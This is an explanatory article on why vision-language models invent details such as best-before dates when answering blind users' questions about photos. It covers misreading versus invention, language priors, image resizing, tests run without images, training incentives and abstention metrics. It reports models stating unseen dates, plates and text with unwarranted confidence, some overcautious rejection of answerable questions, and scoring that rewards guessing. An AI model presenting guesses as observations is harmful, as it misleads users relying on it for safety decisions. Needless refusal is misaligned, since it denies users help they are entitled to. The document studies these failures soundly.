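# Invented factual details in answers about images: causes, measurement, detection and prevention

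## What counts as an invented detail

A vision-language model is a computer program that takes an image and text as input and produces text. It is commonly used for image question answering, in which a person asks a question about a photograph and gets a short answer. Blind and low-vision people use phone apps every day to ask about packages, letters, screens and clothes in this way. Most of the content in the answers describes the photograph, but some of it does not come from the photograph.

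For example, a blind person might photograph a milk carton to find out whether the milk is still good. The picture shows the brand name and the fat content, but the date is on the top fold, outside the frame. The person asks for the best-before date, and the model answers, "The best-before date is 14 March." Nothing in the picture supports that answer, and it is worded just as it would be if the date were visible.

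The 14 March in that answer is an invented detail, a specific statement that the image does not support but that the model presents as something it read or saw. "The milk is probably fine" is too vague to count. "I can't see a date, but fresh milk keeps for days, not months" is specific enough, but it isn't presented as something read from the image. Researchers usually class invented details as hallucination, a broader term that also covers wrong colours, wrong counts and objects that aren't there. For *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, Hildebrandt (2026) interviewed the language-technology researcher Anders Søgaard about tests of 13 models. Søgaard emphasises the lack of any signal of doubt, since the hardest questions often get the most confident answers, even when the image contains too little information to answer them.

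A model invents a date rather than gibberish partly because of its language prior, which is the text it would predict before taking the image into account. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) isolates this prior by asking several models which of four things is visible in an image, without sending an image. GPT-5 picked a person's arm, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked a purple and white striped wall, and Qwen-Max answered with a red and white striped wall, which wasn't among the options.

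### Four photographs of the same carton

A misreading is an error about text that is legible in the image. If a date is in the frame, sharp, and reads 13 MAR, a model that answers 18 March has misread it. Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns text in an image into machine-readable characters, is much older than vision-language models and has always produced misreadings. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people about errors in their apps. One participant was quite used to hearing "dot corn" for "dot com", because the software mistakes the m for an r and an n.

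A language prior can also cause errors when the text is legible. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, ran OCR software and vision-language models over typewritten files from the Uruguayan dictatorship, and some of the models corrected the typists' spelling mistakes despite instructions to preserve the spelling. This is still a misreading under the definition above, because the letters were on the page and the answer got them wrong. A sighted person can check what the photograph shows by looking at it, whereas it is hard to establish what happened inside the model.

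Suppose part of the date is blurred, so that the "1" and the "MAR" are legible but the second digit is a smear. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a useful rule for this, written for damaged identity cards, receipts and prescriptions. It sorts characters into those that are clear, those that are partly hidden but that a person could still make out, and those that nobody could make out. A model should output the first two kinds and leave a gap for the last. A wrong digit is therefore a misreading if a person could make out the smear, but any digit is an invention if nobody could. In the second case, the answer "14 March" is a correct reading with one invented character, and it could be off by as much as five days because the true date could be anything from the 10th to the 19th. An honest and useful answer would have been "Between 10 and 19 March, but I can't read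 the second digit."

In an example from He and colleagues, the "t" and the "i" in the word "Beautiful" are covered up. Any reader of English fills that gap without noticing, and this does no harm. But if a digit in a date is covered, the remaining digits don't determine what it was. Gardella and colleagues observe more generally that context constrains names and dates less than ordinary words, and that models fill them in incorrectly more often.

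If the date is out of frame, the model has no characters to misread, so any date it gives is invented. It should abstain, which means declining to give the requested detail and ideally explaining why ("the date isn't in this picture, try the top of the carton"). Models do abstain, but not always when it would help. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks as they used an app built on GPT-4o. When the app declined questions about text, it was mostly because the content looked sensitive. When the text was unreadable, it gave confident-sounding answers anyway.

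The last photograph shows a package that never had a date, which is not unusual. *Regulation (EU) No 1169/2011* (2011), in the version that applies in the UK, does not require a best-before date on wine, vinegar, cooking salt, solid sugar or most uncut fresh fruit and vegetables. Milk is not on that list. In the United States, however, federal law requires a date only on infant formula, according to the Food Safety and Inspection Service's *Food Product Dating*, so an American milk carton could have no date as far as federal rules go. Any date the model gives is again invented, but a good answer is harder to give here because a photograph of one side of a carton looks the same whether the date is on another side or nowhere. "I see no date in this picture" is true either way, while "This carton has no date" goes beyond the picture and would itself be an invented detail if the date turned out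 to be on the lid.

Researchers draw the line between misreading and invention in different places. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark errors in 20,000 answers and captions, with separate labels for "Invention" and "OCR Problem", but counted both as hallucination. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues define a hallucination as information without matching visual evidence, so they count a misread aeroplane seat number as one. Gardella and colleagues separate the two by the type of mistake. They classify an "e" read as a "c" as a recognition error, and a plausible word that lacks visual evidence or contradicts it as a hallucination. They add that OCR research has no agreed definition of hallucination. Hallucination rates from these studies therefore can't be compared without checking which errors each study counted.

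### Inference, background knowledge and wrong interpretation

Many good answers go beyond what is strictly visible. If half a logo is in the frame and only one dairy has a logo like that, naming the dairy is a fair inference. The guidelines that Mickus and colleagues gave their annotators accept "a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in view, but treat calling a generic beach "a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination. The difference is how many alternatives the evidence leaves open. The front of a milk carton, for example, is compatible with any date on which that dairy's milk might expire, so an answer that gives a specific date from it has invented a detail.

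Background knowledge is different because it doesn't come from the image and needn't be presented as if it did. The Food Safety and Inspection Service states that high-acid canned foods such as tomatoes keep their best quality for 12 to 18 months. A model that repeats this as a general fact about canned tomatoes has invented nothing, but it invents a detail if it adds 18 months to a guessed canning date and reports the result as the date on the tin. Grounding, which means tying each part of an answer to a region of the image or to another stated source, distinguishes the two cases because the shelf life has a source and the date doesn't. Mickus and colleagues use a stricter rule, counting any factual claim that the image can't verify as a hallucination, though they exempt expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like". Their rule is easier for annotators to apply, but it would also penalise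 much of what makes an assistant helpful.

An answer can also get the meaning wrong when the software has read every character correctly. One person Alharbi and colleagues interviewed used Seeing AI, Microsoft's app for blind users, to read documents at work. For a form with the date "10/01", the app's output was "You need to complete this paperwork by October 1st". The correct date was January 10th, so the app was off by almost nine months. (Alharbi and colleagues describe the mix-up the other way round, but October 1st is what the month-first reading gives.) The app interpreted the date as month-first and spoke only the result, so the user never heard the "10/01" that would have revealed the ambiguity.

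A model can transcribe the numbers on a food package correctly and still invent a detail by misstating what they mean. Labels under the European regulation run day, month, year, so "10/01" on a British milk carton means 10 January. American cans often carry production codes, which the Food Safety and Inspection Service warns shoppers not to mistake for best-before dates. Graded American egg cartons show the packing day as a number from 001 to 365, so a model that calls "045" an expiry date could badly mislead someone.

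### A guess that happens to be right

In the earlier carton example, the date is out of frame. Suppose the model answers 14 March, and a sighted neighbour turns the carton round and finds that date printed on it. Does a detail count as invented if it is correct but not visible in the image?

The date was correct, but it still counts as an invented detail under the definition because the image did not support it. This can seem pedantic, and work on text summarisation gives that objection some force. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of what summarising systems add without support in the source text is true and can be useful background. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) goes further and defends such additions when they are factually correct and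 improve the summary.

The argument doesn't carry over well to the carton. A summary that supplies a minister's first name draws on a fact that the system may well have learned and that a reader can look up. A reader can't look up the date on one particular carton, and general knowledge doesn't include it, so a correct answer is luck. If the carton could carry any of ten dates with equal probability, the guess would be right one time in ten, but the user would hear it stated with the same confidence whether it was right or wrong.

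Lucky answers are common enough to distort test results. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) split 93 scenes into layers, a background plus individual objects, and marked which layers each question depended on. In some runs they showed the model one layer at a time. Nearly three in ten of the correct answers came before the model had seen the layer that supported them. Accuracy across those runs was 40.1 percent, but 28.7 percent without the early answers. The researchers think the models answered from what such scenes usually contain, which works when scenes are ordinary and predictable. Dates are much less predictable, so guessing the date on a milk carton should succeed less often. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) raises the same concern about vision benchmarks generally, where correct answers may rest on language priors or coarse visual cues rather than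 the details in the image.

### "Use by" and "best before"

How much a wrong date on a food label matters depends on the kind of date. According to the Food Standards Agency's *Best before and use-by dates*, the official British guidance, a use-by date is about safety, and nobody should eat the food after it, even if it looks and smells fine. Food past its best-before date is safe but may have lost some taste or texture, because that date is about quality.

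Milk can carry either a use-by or a best-before date. The Food Standards Agency advises never using milk past a use-by date, whatever it smells like, whereas sniffing is a reasonable test for milk with a best-before date. In Ireland, milk typically has a use-by date, according to the Food Safety Authority of Ireland's *Shelf life Best before and Use by Dates*. So the model's sentence about the carton may contain two inventions, the 14 March and the words "best before". An invented date that is too early wastes some milk. If it is too late, the user might still smell that the milk is off, but that test is valid only for best-before milk. The invented "best before" could do more damage, because someone who wrongly hears it will rely on smell, which can't detect the bacteria that cause food poisoning.

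The same words mean different things elsewhere. In the United States, the Food Safety and Inspection Service treats "Use-By" as a quality date, except on infant formula. California departed from this in July 2026 with a law that reserves "Use By" for safety and "Best if Used By" for quality, and bans "sell by" labels (Fortune, 2026).

### VizWiz, a collection of real questions

The milk carton is close to a real case. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) quotes a blind person's recorded question, the start of which the phone had cut off: "Sell by or use by date of this carton of milk". The question comes from VizWiz, a phone app released in May 2011. Users took a picture, spoke a question and got an answer from paid crowd workers, software or their own contacts. Over four years, 11,045 people asked 72,205 questions through the app.

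Gurari and colleagues turned part of that material into a public dataset of the same name. They started with the 48,169 questions whose askers had agreed to share them, replaced the voice recordings with transcripts, and removed anything that might identify or endanger someone. This left 31,173 pairs of photographs and questions. Earlier datasets mostly paired clear pictures from the web with questions from people who could see them. In this dataset, the photographers could not check their pictures, and some are blurred, badly lit or partly blocked by a finger over the lens.

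For each pair, ten crowd workers in the United States wrote a short answer. They could instead choose "Unsuitable Image" if the picture was too poor to answer from, such as an all-black or very blurry one, or "Unanswerable" if the question could not be answered from the picture. For 28.63 percent of the questions, at least half of the ten workers chose one of these two options. In one published example, the question is "When is the expiration date?" and the agreed answer is "unanswerable".

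The two labels fit the photographs of the carton fairly well. A date too blurred to read belongs under the first. A date that is out of frame and a date that was never printed both belong under the second, and the label alone doesn't distinguish between them. The privacy filter removed prescriptions, among other things, so the collection probably has few of the medicine labels where an invented dose would be most dangerous.

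## Why a model writes a date it cannot read

Suppose a user photographs the milk carton at 4000 by 3000 pixels, and this time the date is in the frame, in capitals ten pixels tall. A sighted person who zooms in can read it, but some services shrink large photographs before the model processes them. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, worked out the rules of four vendors. Claude would receive this photograph at 2212 by 1659 pixels, so the capitals would be about 5.5 pixels tall. Gemini seems to keep about 2300 pixels on the long side. OpenAI's default setting keeps the photograph at full size, though it rejects much larger ones.

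Vohra and Xu tested how small text can be and still be read by having seven models read random five-character codes printed on plain grey images. On images small enough that no service shrinks them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read half the codes at a letter height of 4.2 pixels, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so at 4.7. The date on the carton would be just large enough to read if it were as sharp as the codes. If the user held the phone twice as far away, the capitals would be less than three pixels tall in the image the models received, and both models would probably fail to read them.

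Handheld photographs are rarely that crisp. For *Hawkeye* (2026), Tang and Shin had people walk backwards while filming objects with text on them. Nearly a third of the objects were food and drink packaging. Models began to fail on this footage when letters were about 20 pixels high, compared with about 5 pixels on clean digital text. A date large enough to read in a clean image can therefore still be unreadable in a shaky one.

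### From patches to words

After any resizing, the software cuts the image into small square patches, and a neural network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. Claude uses one token, the unit of input a language model processes, for every square of 28 by 28 pixels. At 5.5 pixels tall, "14 MAR" could fit entirely inside one of about 4,700 squares. A smaller network, the projector, then converts the encoder's output into the form the language model uses for text. Tang and Shin write this path as K = P(E(patchify(I))), where I is the image, E the encoder, P the projector and K the resulting visual tokens. A smeared date produces visual tokens just as a sharp one does, and no step has to flag it as unreadable.

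The language model writes its answer one token at a time, usually a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

p(next token | image, question, text so far)

These probabilities always add up to one, so there is always a next token, however little the image contains. The "text so far" also narrows the options as the sentence grows. Once an answer begins "The best-before date is", nearly every natural continuation is a date, so a refusal is most likely at the first word. The grammar and confident tone come from training on text, so a smear in the photograph doesn't affect either.

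### One smudged digit

The year on a tin's label reads "202" followed by a smudged digit that could be a 3, an 8 or a 6. The likelihood of each digit, meaning the probability that it would leave this smudge, is 0.5 for the 3, 0.4 for the 8 and 0.1 for the 6. The smudge looks most like a 3, but most tins that people ask about are not years out of date, so the language prior favours 2028. Bayes' rule multiplies each digit's likelihood by its prior probability, then divides by the total, here 0.36, so that the results add up to one.

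| Digit | Likelihood from the pixels | Language prior | Product | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The model writes 2028 because the prior made the 8 more likely than the 3 by three to one, while the pixels made the 3 more likely by only five to four. With sharper print, the model would have written 2023. If the likelihoods were 0.98 for the 3 and 0.01 for each of the other two digits, the prior would hardly matter, and the combined probability of the 3 would be 0.96.

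If the date is out of frame, the photograph is equally compatible with every digit, so the likelihoods are equal and cancel when the probabilities are normalized. The combined probabilities are then the same as the prior, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The model again writes 2028, in the same words.

Using a prior can be reasonable. If six in ten such tins say 2028, then 8 is the best single guess, and Tang and Shin trained a model to use context in this way. Their model should be able to recover the word "Dosage" on a blurry medicine bottle even if the "D" and the "g" are unreadable, though context can't supply the number that follows. People also check dates to catch the unusual tin that expired years ago, and the prior makes the model less likely to report an unusual date. The spoken answer also leaves out the 28 percent chance that the tin says 2023.

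The calculation is an idealisation. A network computes a single set of probabilities from the image, the question and the text so far, without separating likelihoods from priors, and nothing forces the result to agree with Bayes' rule. Still, the idealisation makes the testable predictions that the model should give the printed date when the print is clear, even if the prior favours another, and should answer from the prior when there is no image.

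### Legible text that looks wrong

Printing words with the wrong letters can test whether a model follows the pixels or its prior. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) took 1,455 passages of English, Chinese and Korean web text, changed about 5 percent of the characters and rendered each passage as a clean one-page document. In some versions they shuffled the letters inside a word, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". In others they substituted random letters or look-alikes. Fifteen systems then transcribed the pages. The correct transcription was the text as printed, so writing "standard" for "sdanartd" was an error. All the evidence was on the page, unlike in the damaged documents of He and colleagues, where part of it is missing.

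On the English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate of the conventional OCR programs Tesseract and docTR by less than 0.8 percentage points. It rose by 0.6 to 3.4 points for most general-purpose vision-language models, and by as much as 6.9 for InternVL3.5-4B.

The kind of error is more informative than the number of errors. When the conventional programs got a scrambled word wrong, they never produced the original word. Qwen3.5-4B did so in 27 percent of its errors, and olmOCR-2-7B, a vision-language model specialised for OCR, in 59 percent. (The paper's text describes these figures as shares of all altered words, but its table breaks down only the errors.) Since Qwen3.5-4B got 3 percent of the scrambled words wrong, it changed fewer than one in a hundred back to the original. The effect is small, but the print was perfectly legible, and the prior should matter least when print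 is easy to read.

Lee and colleagues also highlighted one word per page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B what it was, which is closer to asking for a date. The model transcribed 96 percent of unaltered words exactly, but only 69 percent of scrambled ones. It gave the original word in place of the scrambled one in 4.9 percent of cases, and never did so when the letters were random. That fits the calculation, because a prior can only favor a word that the pixels could plausibly show, and "xkpmewqi" is too different from "standard". The model restored 8 to 10 percent of scrambled words with four to six letters, but none with eight or more.

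Inattention does not seem to be the cause. In several of the layers that Lee and colleagues examined, the model put more attention on a scrambled word than on the same word unscrambled. They also compared the network's internal activity for the two versions. Of the 20 words the model restored, 19 were in the quarter of cases where final-layer activity was most similar. They conclude that this similarity determines whether the model restores a word. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the final layer comes directly before the output. If the model is about to write "standard" in both cases, its activity there should be similar whatever the cause.

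They also suggest that systems with stronger language priors rewrite more. Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose model, is an exception. Its errors on the English pages rose by at most 0.23 points, and it restored no scrambled words. Its language prior is presumably no weaker than that of a model with four billion parameters, so a strong prior must be compatible with faithful reading.

*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, comparing five vision-language models with the conventional programs Tesseract and Kraken on old books in Ancient Greek and Arabic. The researchers changed characters in the source texts and rendered the altered texts as new pages. At the strongest setting, the typical share of wrong characters rose by 13 to 42 percentage points for the vision-language models in Greek and by 11 to 26 points in Arabic, compared with 3 to 6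 points for the conventional programs in both languages. Shuffling the order of intact words had little effect on any system, so the models seem to rely more on familiar words than on sensible sentences.

Karamolegkou and colleagues caution that the models may find unfamiliar letter sequences hard to read, without repairing anything. Lee and colleagues' test gives better evidence of repair, because the models restored English words that were nowhere on the page. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) reports a similar weakness with text in everyday scenes, where models read meaningful words correctly but fail when meaningless strings replace them.

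For three of the models, Karamolegkou and colleagues also measured how much each token depended on the image by comparing its probability with and without the picture. If the language prior causes fluent errors, a wrong but real word should depend on the image less than a confusion between two similar letters does. In Greek, this was true for olmOCR-2-7B, but Qwen3-VL-8B showed the reverse and Qwen3-VL-2B showed no clear difference. In Arabic, the results for all three models leaned towards the prior as the explanation. A fluent wrong word in a transcript therefore does not prove that the model ignored the page.

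### Answers about images that aren't there

When a word on a legible page is scrambled, the visible letters conflict with the model's expectation of what the word should be. A date outside the frame provides no visual evidence, so only the expectation remains. The experiments closest to this case withhold the image entirely.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them without the pictures to leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60 percent of the time. When asked for a licence plate number, Gemini-3-Pro gave "BYR 3342" and said it was a Texas plate. When asked to transcribe a handwritten note, it answered "Remember to check the expiration date of the milk before drinking it."

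Different models invented different details. For the same missing newspaper, Gemini-3-Pro said the language was Spanish and quoted mastheads, but at a lower reasoning setting it said the language was Chinese. The prior explanation predicts this variation because without an image the answers have no common source. The prompt also affected how often models invented details. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models invented details 90 to 100 percent of the time. The companies' own chat apps detected the missing image more often than the models alone did, but not when the prompt included the words "Number of attachments: 1". An app that adds such a line automatically could cause the same problem when an upload fails.

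A black image gives similar results. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) asked a model to judge whether sentences were true of pictures, but replaced the pictures with black images. When one sentence mentioned basketball players, the model reported two people in basketball jerseys. A question such as "What is the best-before date?" can supply the content of an invented detail in the same way, because it presupposes that there is a date.

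Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compared black images with real but wrong ones. They asked ten openly available models 1,000 questions, each with an image that couldn't support an answer. Depending on the model, 45 to 88 percent of responses were written as if the image could. Those rates are somewhat too high because the automated judge was stricter than people. In a check on one model, human labels gave a rate of 39 percent, compared with the judge's 45.

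For that model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate was 74 percent on black images, 38 percent on wrong images of the same kind and 24 percent on unrelated images. The carton with its date out of frame is most like a wrong image of the same kind, because it is a real photograph of the right type of object. Results from black images may therefore overstate how often a model invents a date in practice.

Models are better at detecting a missing image when the question is about reading text, but they still answer many such questions. Ahmed and colleagues also gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, questions from ten existing collections with the images removed. On TextVQA, a collection of questions about text in photographs, the models declined 49 percent of the time on average and answered 33 percent of the time. The remaining responses were empty, mostly from GPT-5.5. The models' accuracy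 on TextVQA was 9 percent without the images and 84 percent with them. On multiple-choice microscopy questions, they answered 86 percent of the time without the images and almost never declined.

In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), three open models refused none of 1,300 questions asked without the images. A fourth, Gemma-4-31B, refused nearly every question about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 counting questions. Models may be especially likely to give an answer when a question calls for a number, though a single model is weak evidence for that.

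### What training rewards

Ahmed and colleagues trace these answers to the way models learn. During training, a model sees an image, a question and the right answer, and the training procedure penalises it for giving that answer a low probability. They prove that a model which makes the best possible use of the question but ignores the image incurs an extra penalty equal to

I(A; V | Q)

The extra penalty for ignoring the image is the information that the image V carries about the answer A once the question Q is known. If the question alone is nearly enough to predict the answer, this penalty is close to zero, and training barely distinguishes a model that uses the image from one that ignores it.

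This argument is weaker than it seems for best-before dates. The question reveals almost nothing about the date, so a model that ignores the label will usually get it wrong. Training therefore rewards models for reading labels when they are legible, and the rise from 9 to 84 percent on TextVQA supports this.

A second argument in the same paper applies better to the carton. The training examples contain no missing or mismatched images, so training does not determine what the model should do with one. Ahmed and colleagues assume, but do not show, that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question. Its answer would then be roughly the one it would give for the most typical image. This is the equal-likelihood case from the tin, except that the likelihoods concern whole pictures instead of single digits.

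They have direct evidence that the training examples matter. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on only questions with valid images, its rate of unsupported answers rose from 45 to 96 percent. When they added black images with a refusal as the correct answer, the rate fell to zero on black images but stayed at 92 percent on wrong images. The model had learned to refuse only when the image was black, so it may still invent a date when a carton is photographed from the wrong side. Scoring rules that reward guessing may make the problem worse, because a guess is sometimes correct but a refusal is never counted as correct.

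### Errors the prior does not explain

A prior influences what a model writes when an image has too few pixels to read, but a model can misread the image without one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, had five open models read random numbers of three, five or seven digits. Because the digits were random, expectation could do little to help or mislead the models. The researchers reduced the detail in the digits while keeping their size in the image the same. For all five models, accuracy rose steeply as the detail increased from four to eight pixels of letter height, then levelled off. The researchers found that the digits became hard for people to read at about the same point. These models are old now, but current models' accuracy on Vohra and Xu's codes shows the same dependence on size.

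Text that people can read only by squinting helps to separate the two causes. In *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,076 images in which letters are hidden in the coarse shapes of a scene. People scored 98.6 out of 100 at transcribing the letters, while Qwen3.5-9B scored 26.5. The researchers then tested what information the model's vision encoder had extracted from similar, artificially generated images. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, using the encoder's output to detect whether an image contained hidden text scored above 0.95, but using it to identify the character scored at most 0.72 for Chinese and 0.61 for Latin letters.

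An encoder that detects a date but not its digits would make it easy for the language model to invent the digits. In these images, though, leading models often answered that there was no text, which is a different error from inventing a string.

Peng and colleagues then gave the same model a shrunken copy of each image alongside the original. Shrinking blurs away the distracting fine texture, and the score rose to 59 without any retraining. In their worked example, the model's wrong guesses changed from characters that sound like the right one to characters that look like it. With retraining, the score reached 88.6 on the original images alone. The retrained model's guesses still tracked what it would have predicted from text alone almost as closely as before, with the correlation falling only from 0.56 to 0.54. Retraining should have weakened that link more if an overly strong prior had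 been the main problem. Retraining only the vision side brought the score to 71, whereas retraining only the language side barely helped. For this kind of image at least, most of the errors came from perception.

A model can also recognise text and still fail to use it. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on questions it answers correctly when given the same content as text. With letters 15 pixels high, the model recognised the text 86 percent of the time but answered only 64 percent of the questions correctly. When it worked from its own transcript instead, it answered 79 percent correctly. Larger models recognised more text but had the same trouble using it. A model can therefore give a wrong date even when it can transcribe the label, an error that blur or a missing digit does not explain.

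Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.4 percent of words on the original English pages, but 2.9 percent of the unaltered words on pages where other words had been scrambled. The pixels of the unaltered words had not changed, so a calculation that treats each word separately does not explain the extra errors. Perhaps the odd spellings in the "text so far" cause errors in the words that follow.

A model also has no single fixed prior. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 multiple-choice questions without the images. It did worse on all three tests when they told it that the image was missing and that it should guess than when they said nothing. The available evidence was the same both times, so the instruction must have changed how the model used that evidence.

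Finally, the simple calculation doesn't include "I can't read it" as a possible answer. It always yields a digit, even when the date is out of frame, but real models often decline. When Vohra and Xu made their codes far too small to read, the seven models rarely claimed to have read them. However, the prompt explicitly asked whether the code was readable, and a user asking about milk doesn't ask that.

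The models differed more on photographs. Vohra and Xu asked multiple-choice questions about small objects and included an option for "not enough detail to tell". When the detail had been lost, the Claude and Gemini models both chose that option about half the time, but the Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43 to 48 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 9 percent for the Claude models. Since the same details were lost for both, a difference this large more likely comes from how the companies trained the models to handle uncertainty than from the models' predictions of what a photograph shows.

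## How invented details are counted

Suppose a tester photographs 200 food packages and asks two models for the best-before date on each one. The date is legible in 120 of the photographs, so those questions are answerable. In the other 80, the date is blurred, out of frame or missing from the package. Model A always gives a date, while Model B sometimes declines.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
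| Answerable, right date | 108 | 96 |
| Answerable, wrong date | 12 | 4 |
| Answerable, declined | 0 | 20 |
| Unanswerable, invented date | 80 | 16 |
| Unanswerable, declined | 0 | 64 |

The vendors of Model A and Model B could each truthfully advertise their model as the more accurate one. On the answerable questions, Model A scores 90 percent and Model B 80 percent, because Model B gets no credit for the 20 it declined to answer. But 92 of the 200 dates Model A gave are false (46 percent), compared with 20 of the 116 Model B gave (17 percent).

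The wrong dates on legible packages are misreadings, and the dates given for the other 80 packages are inventions. The rate of invention on unanswerable questions is the number of inventions divided by the number of unanswerable questions, which is 100 percent for Model A and 20 percent for Model B. The error rate among answered questions, the 46 and 17 percent above, is the number of false answers of either kind divided by the number of answers given. This rate comes closest to what a blind user experiences, because someone who hears a date doesn't know which kind of photograph it came from. It means little without the coverage, the share of questions that a model answers, which is 100 percent for Model A and 58 percent for Model B.

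Three more measures describe the refusals:

abstention precision = correct refusals / all refusals

abstention recall = correct refusals / all unanswerable questions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Model B declined 84 questions, 64 of them correctly, so its precision is 76 percent. Its recall is 64 out of 80, or 80 percent. Its F1, which is low if either precision or recall is low, is 78 percent. Model A never declined, so its recall is zero and its precision is undefined.

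A model can do well on most of these numbers without being useful. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Contrast* that accuracy alone rewards a model for always answering, and the abstention rate alone rewards it for always declining. F1 has a similar weakness, since a model that declined all 200 questions would have a recall of 100 percent, a precision of 40 percent and an F1 of 57 percent. Zhang and colleagues instead add the right answers to the correct refusals and divide by the number of questions. On that score Model A gets 54 percent, Model B gets 80, and the model that always declines gets 40. The score still treats a needless refusal and an invented date as equally bad, although an invented date is worse for someone deciding whether to drink the milk. A penalty for wrong answers would make the score reflect that difference.

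The share of dates that are false and the abstention precision also depend on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Suppose only 20 of the 200 photographs were unanswerable and both models kept the same rates on each kind of photograph. Model A's dates would then be false 19 percent of the time and Model B's 6 percent. Model B's abstention precision would drop from 76 to 35 percent, although it would still invent a date for one unanswerable photograph in five. The invention rate and abstention recall don't depend on the mix, so they are safer to compare across tests. If a tester publishes all the counts in the table, readers can calculate the other measures.

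### Answers, facts and characters

Each answer so far has contained a single date. Suppose an answer instead reads, "This is a blue one-litre carton of skimmed milk, best before 14 March," and only the date is invented. The invention rate is 100 percent if we count by answer, but 25 percent if we count colour, size, contents and date as separate facts. Padding answers with easy, correct descriptions lowers the rate per fact, but the user still hears the same false date. Counting by answer is biased against long answers, which have more chances to contain at least one error.

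Some tests count the passages, or even the characters, that annotators mark as invented. In one example from Mickus and colleagues, a model says in French that a black sheep is grazing with its head lowered to the lawn. All three annotators judged this to be invented, but one marked four short passages, one marked two longer ones and one marked the whole answer. Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) report in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* that the worst tenth of the answers in the same data contains more than half of all the erroneous characters, so a rate per character mostly reflects a small number of very bad answers.

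When a question asks for one date or one dose, the whole answer is the natural unit to count. For longer descriptions, a tester could count only the details that a user might act on, such as dates, doses and prices, so that correct details about things like colour don't lower the measured error rate.

### Which questions have no answer

The invention rate depends on which questions count as unanswerable. Ten crowd workers answered each VizWiz question, and researchers must choose how many "unanswerable" votes to require. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) used VizWiz questions as training examples of unanswerable questions only if at least seven workers had voted that way. If six workers vote "unanswerable" and four read a date, a majority rule would count a model that gives that date as inventing it. The seven-vote rule would exclude the question.

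Other tests turn answerable questions into unanswerable ones. According to *Dr. No* (2026), UNK-VQA does this by replacing a noun, changing an attribute or mismatching the question and the scene. MM-UPD pairs each solvable multiple-choice question with an unsolvable version, for example one without the correct option. A model gets credit for "dual accuracy" only if it answers the first and declines the second. Pairing would work well for milk cartons too. A tester could photograph the top of each carton, which shows the date, and the side, which doesn't. A model would pass only by reading the date in the first photo and declining to give one for the second, so a model that always answers or always declines would score zero.

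However, editing can leave clues that a question is unanswerable. He and Chen gave small classifiers only the question or only the image and trained them to predict whether the question was answerable, which shouldn't work in a fair test. Classifiers given only the question and its answer options reached 90 percent accuracy on MM-UPD. Those given only the image exceeded 99 percent on one part of TUBench where the test's makers had blanked out cells in tables. If a tester hides dates on cartons behind grey rectangles, a model may learn to decline whenever it sees a grey rectangle.

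The test by He and Chen avoids this problem by using unedited photographs. They had one model write questions about the photographs, discarded those whose wording revealed whether they could be answered, and had another model check the 4,066 remaining questions that supposedly had no answer. Only 926 passed. A person then checked 100 questions from the finished test, both answerable and unanswerable, and found that 93 were labelled correctly. If a question about a small but legible date is wrongly labelled unanswerable, a model that reads the date correctly is counted as inventing it. Only part of the test concerns text. Unreadable text was a reason for 11 percent of the unanswerable questions, and something cut off by the frame was also a reason for 11 percent, with some questions having several reasons.

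The results depended heavily on the prompt. When He and Chen simply asked the questions, eight openly available models declined 11 percent of the unanswerable ones on average, and three commercial models declined 16 percent. When they asked whether a viewer could reliably answer from the image, the open models recognised 78 percent of the unanswerable questions and the commercial models 95 percent. But the commercial models then accepted only 68 percent of the answerable questions, down from 98 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised 99 percent of the unanswerable questions but wrongly rejected 62 percent of the answerable ones. The 11 and 16 percent figures are the relevant ones for everyday use, where people simply ask their questions.

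A tester can also define answerability by what a particular model can do. For a test on recognising dishes, Zhang and colleagues decided that a model should decline a photograph if its first choice was wrong and ten further attempts all failed. This helps to check whether a model declines questions it can't answer, but the set of questions to decline then differs from model to model. It also doesn't fit the definition of an invented detail, which depends on what the image supports. Even under that definition, the tester must choose which version of the image to judge by, because a date may be legible in the original photograph but not in the smaller copy that the model receives. For a user, the original is the fairer standard. The tester should then record the image size, so that readers can tell whether an error arose because the model reads badly or because the service shrank the picture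 too much.

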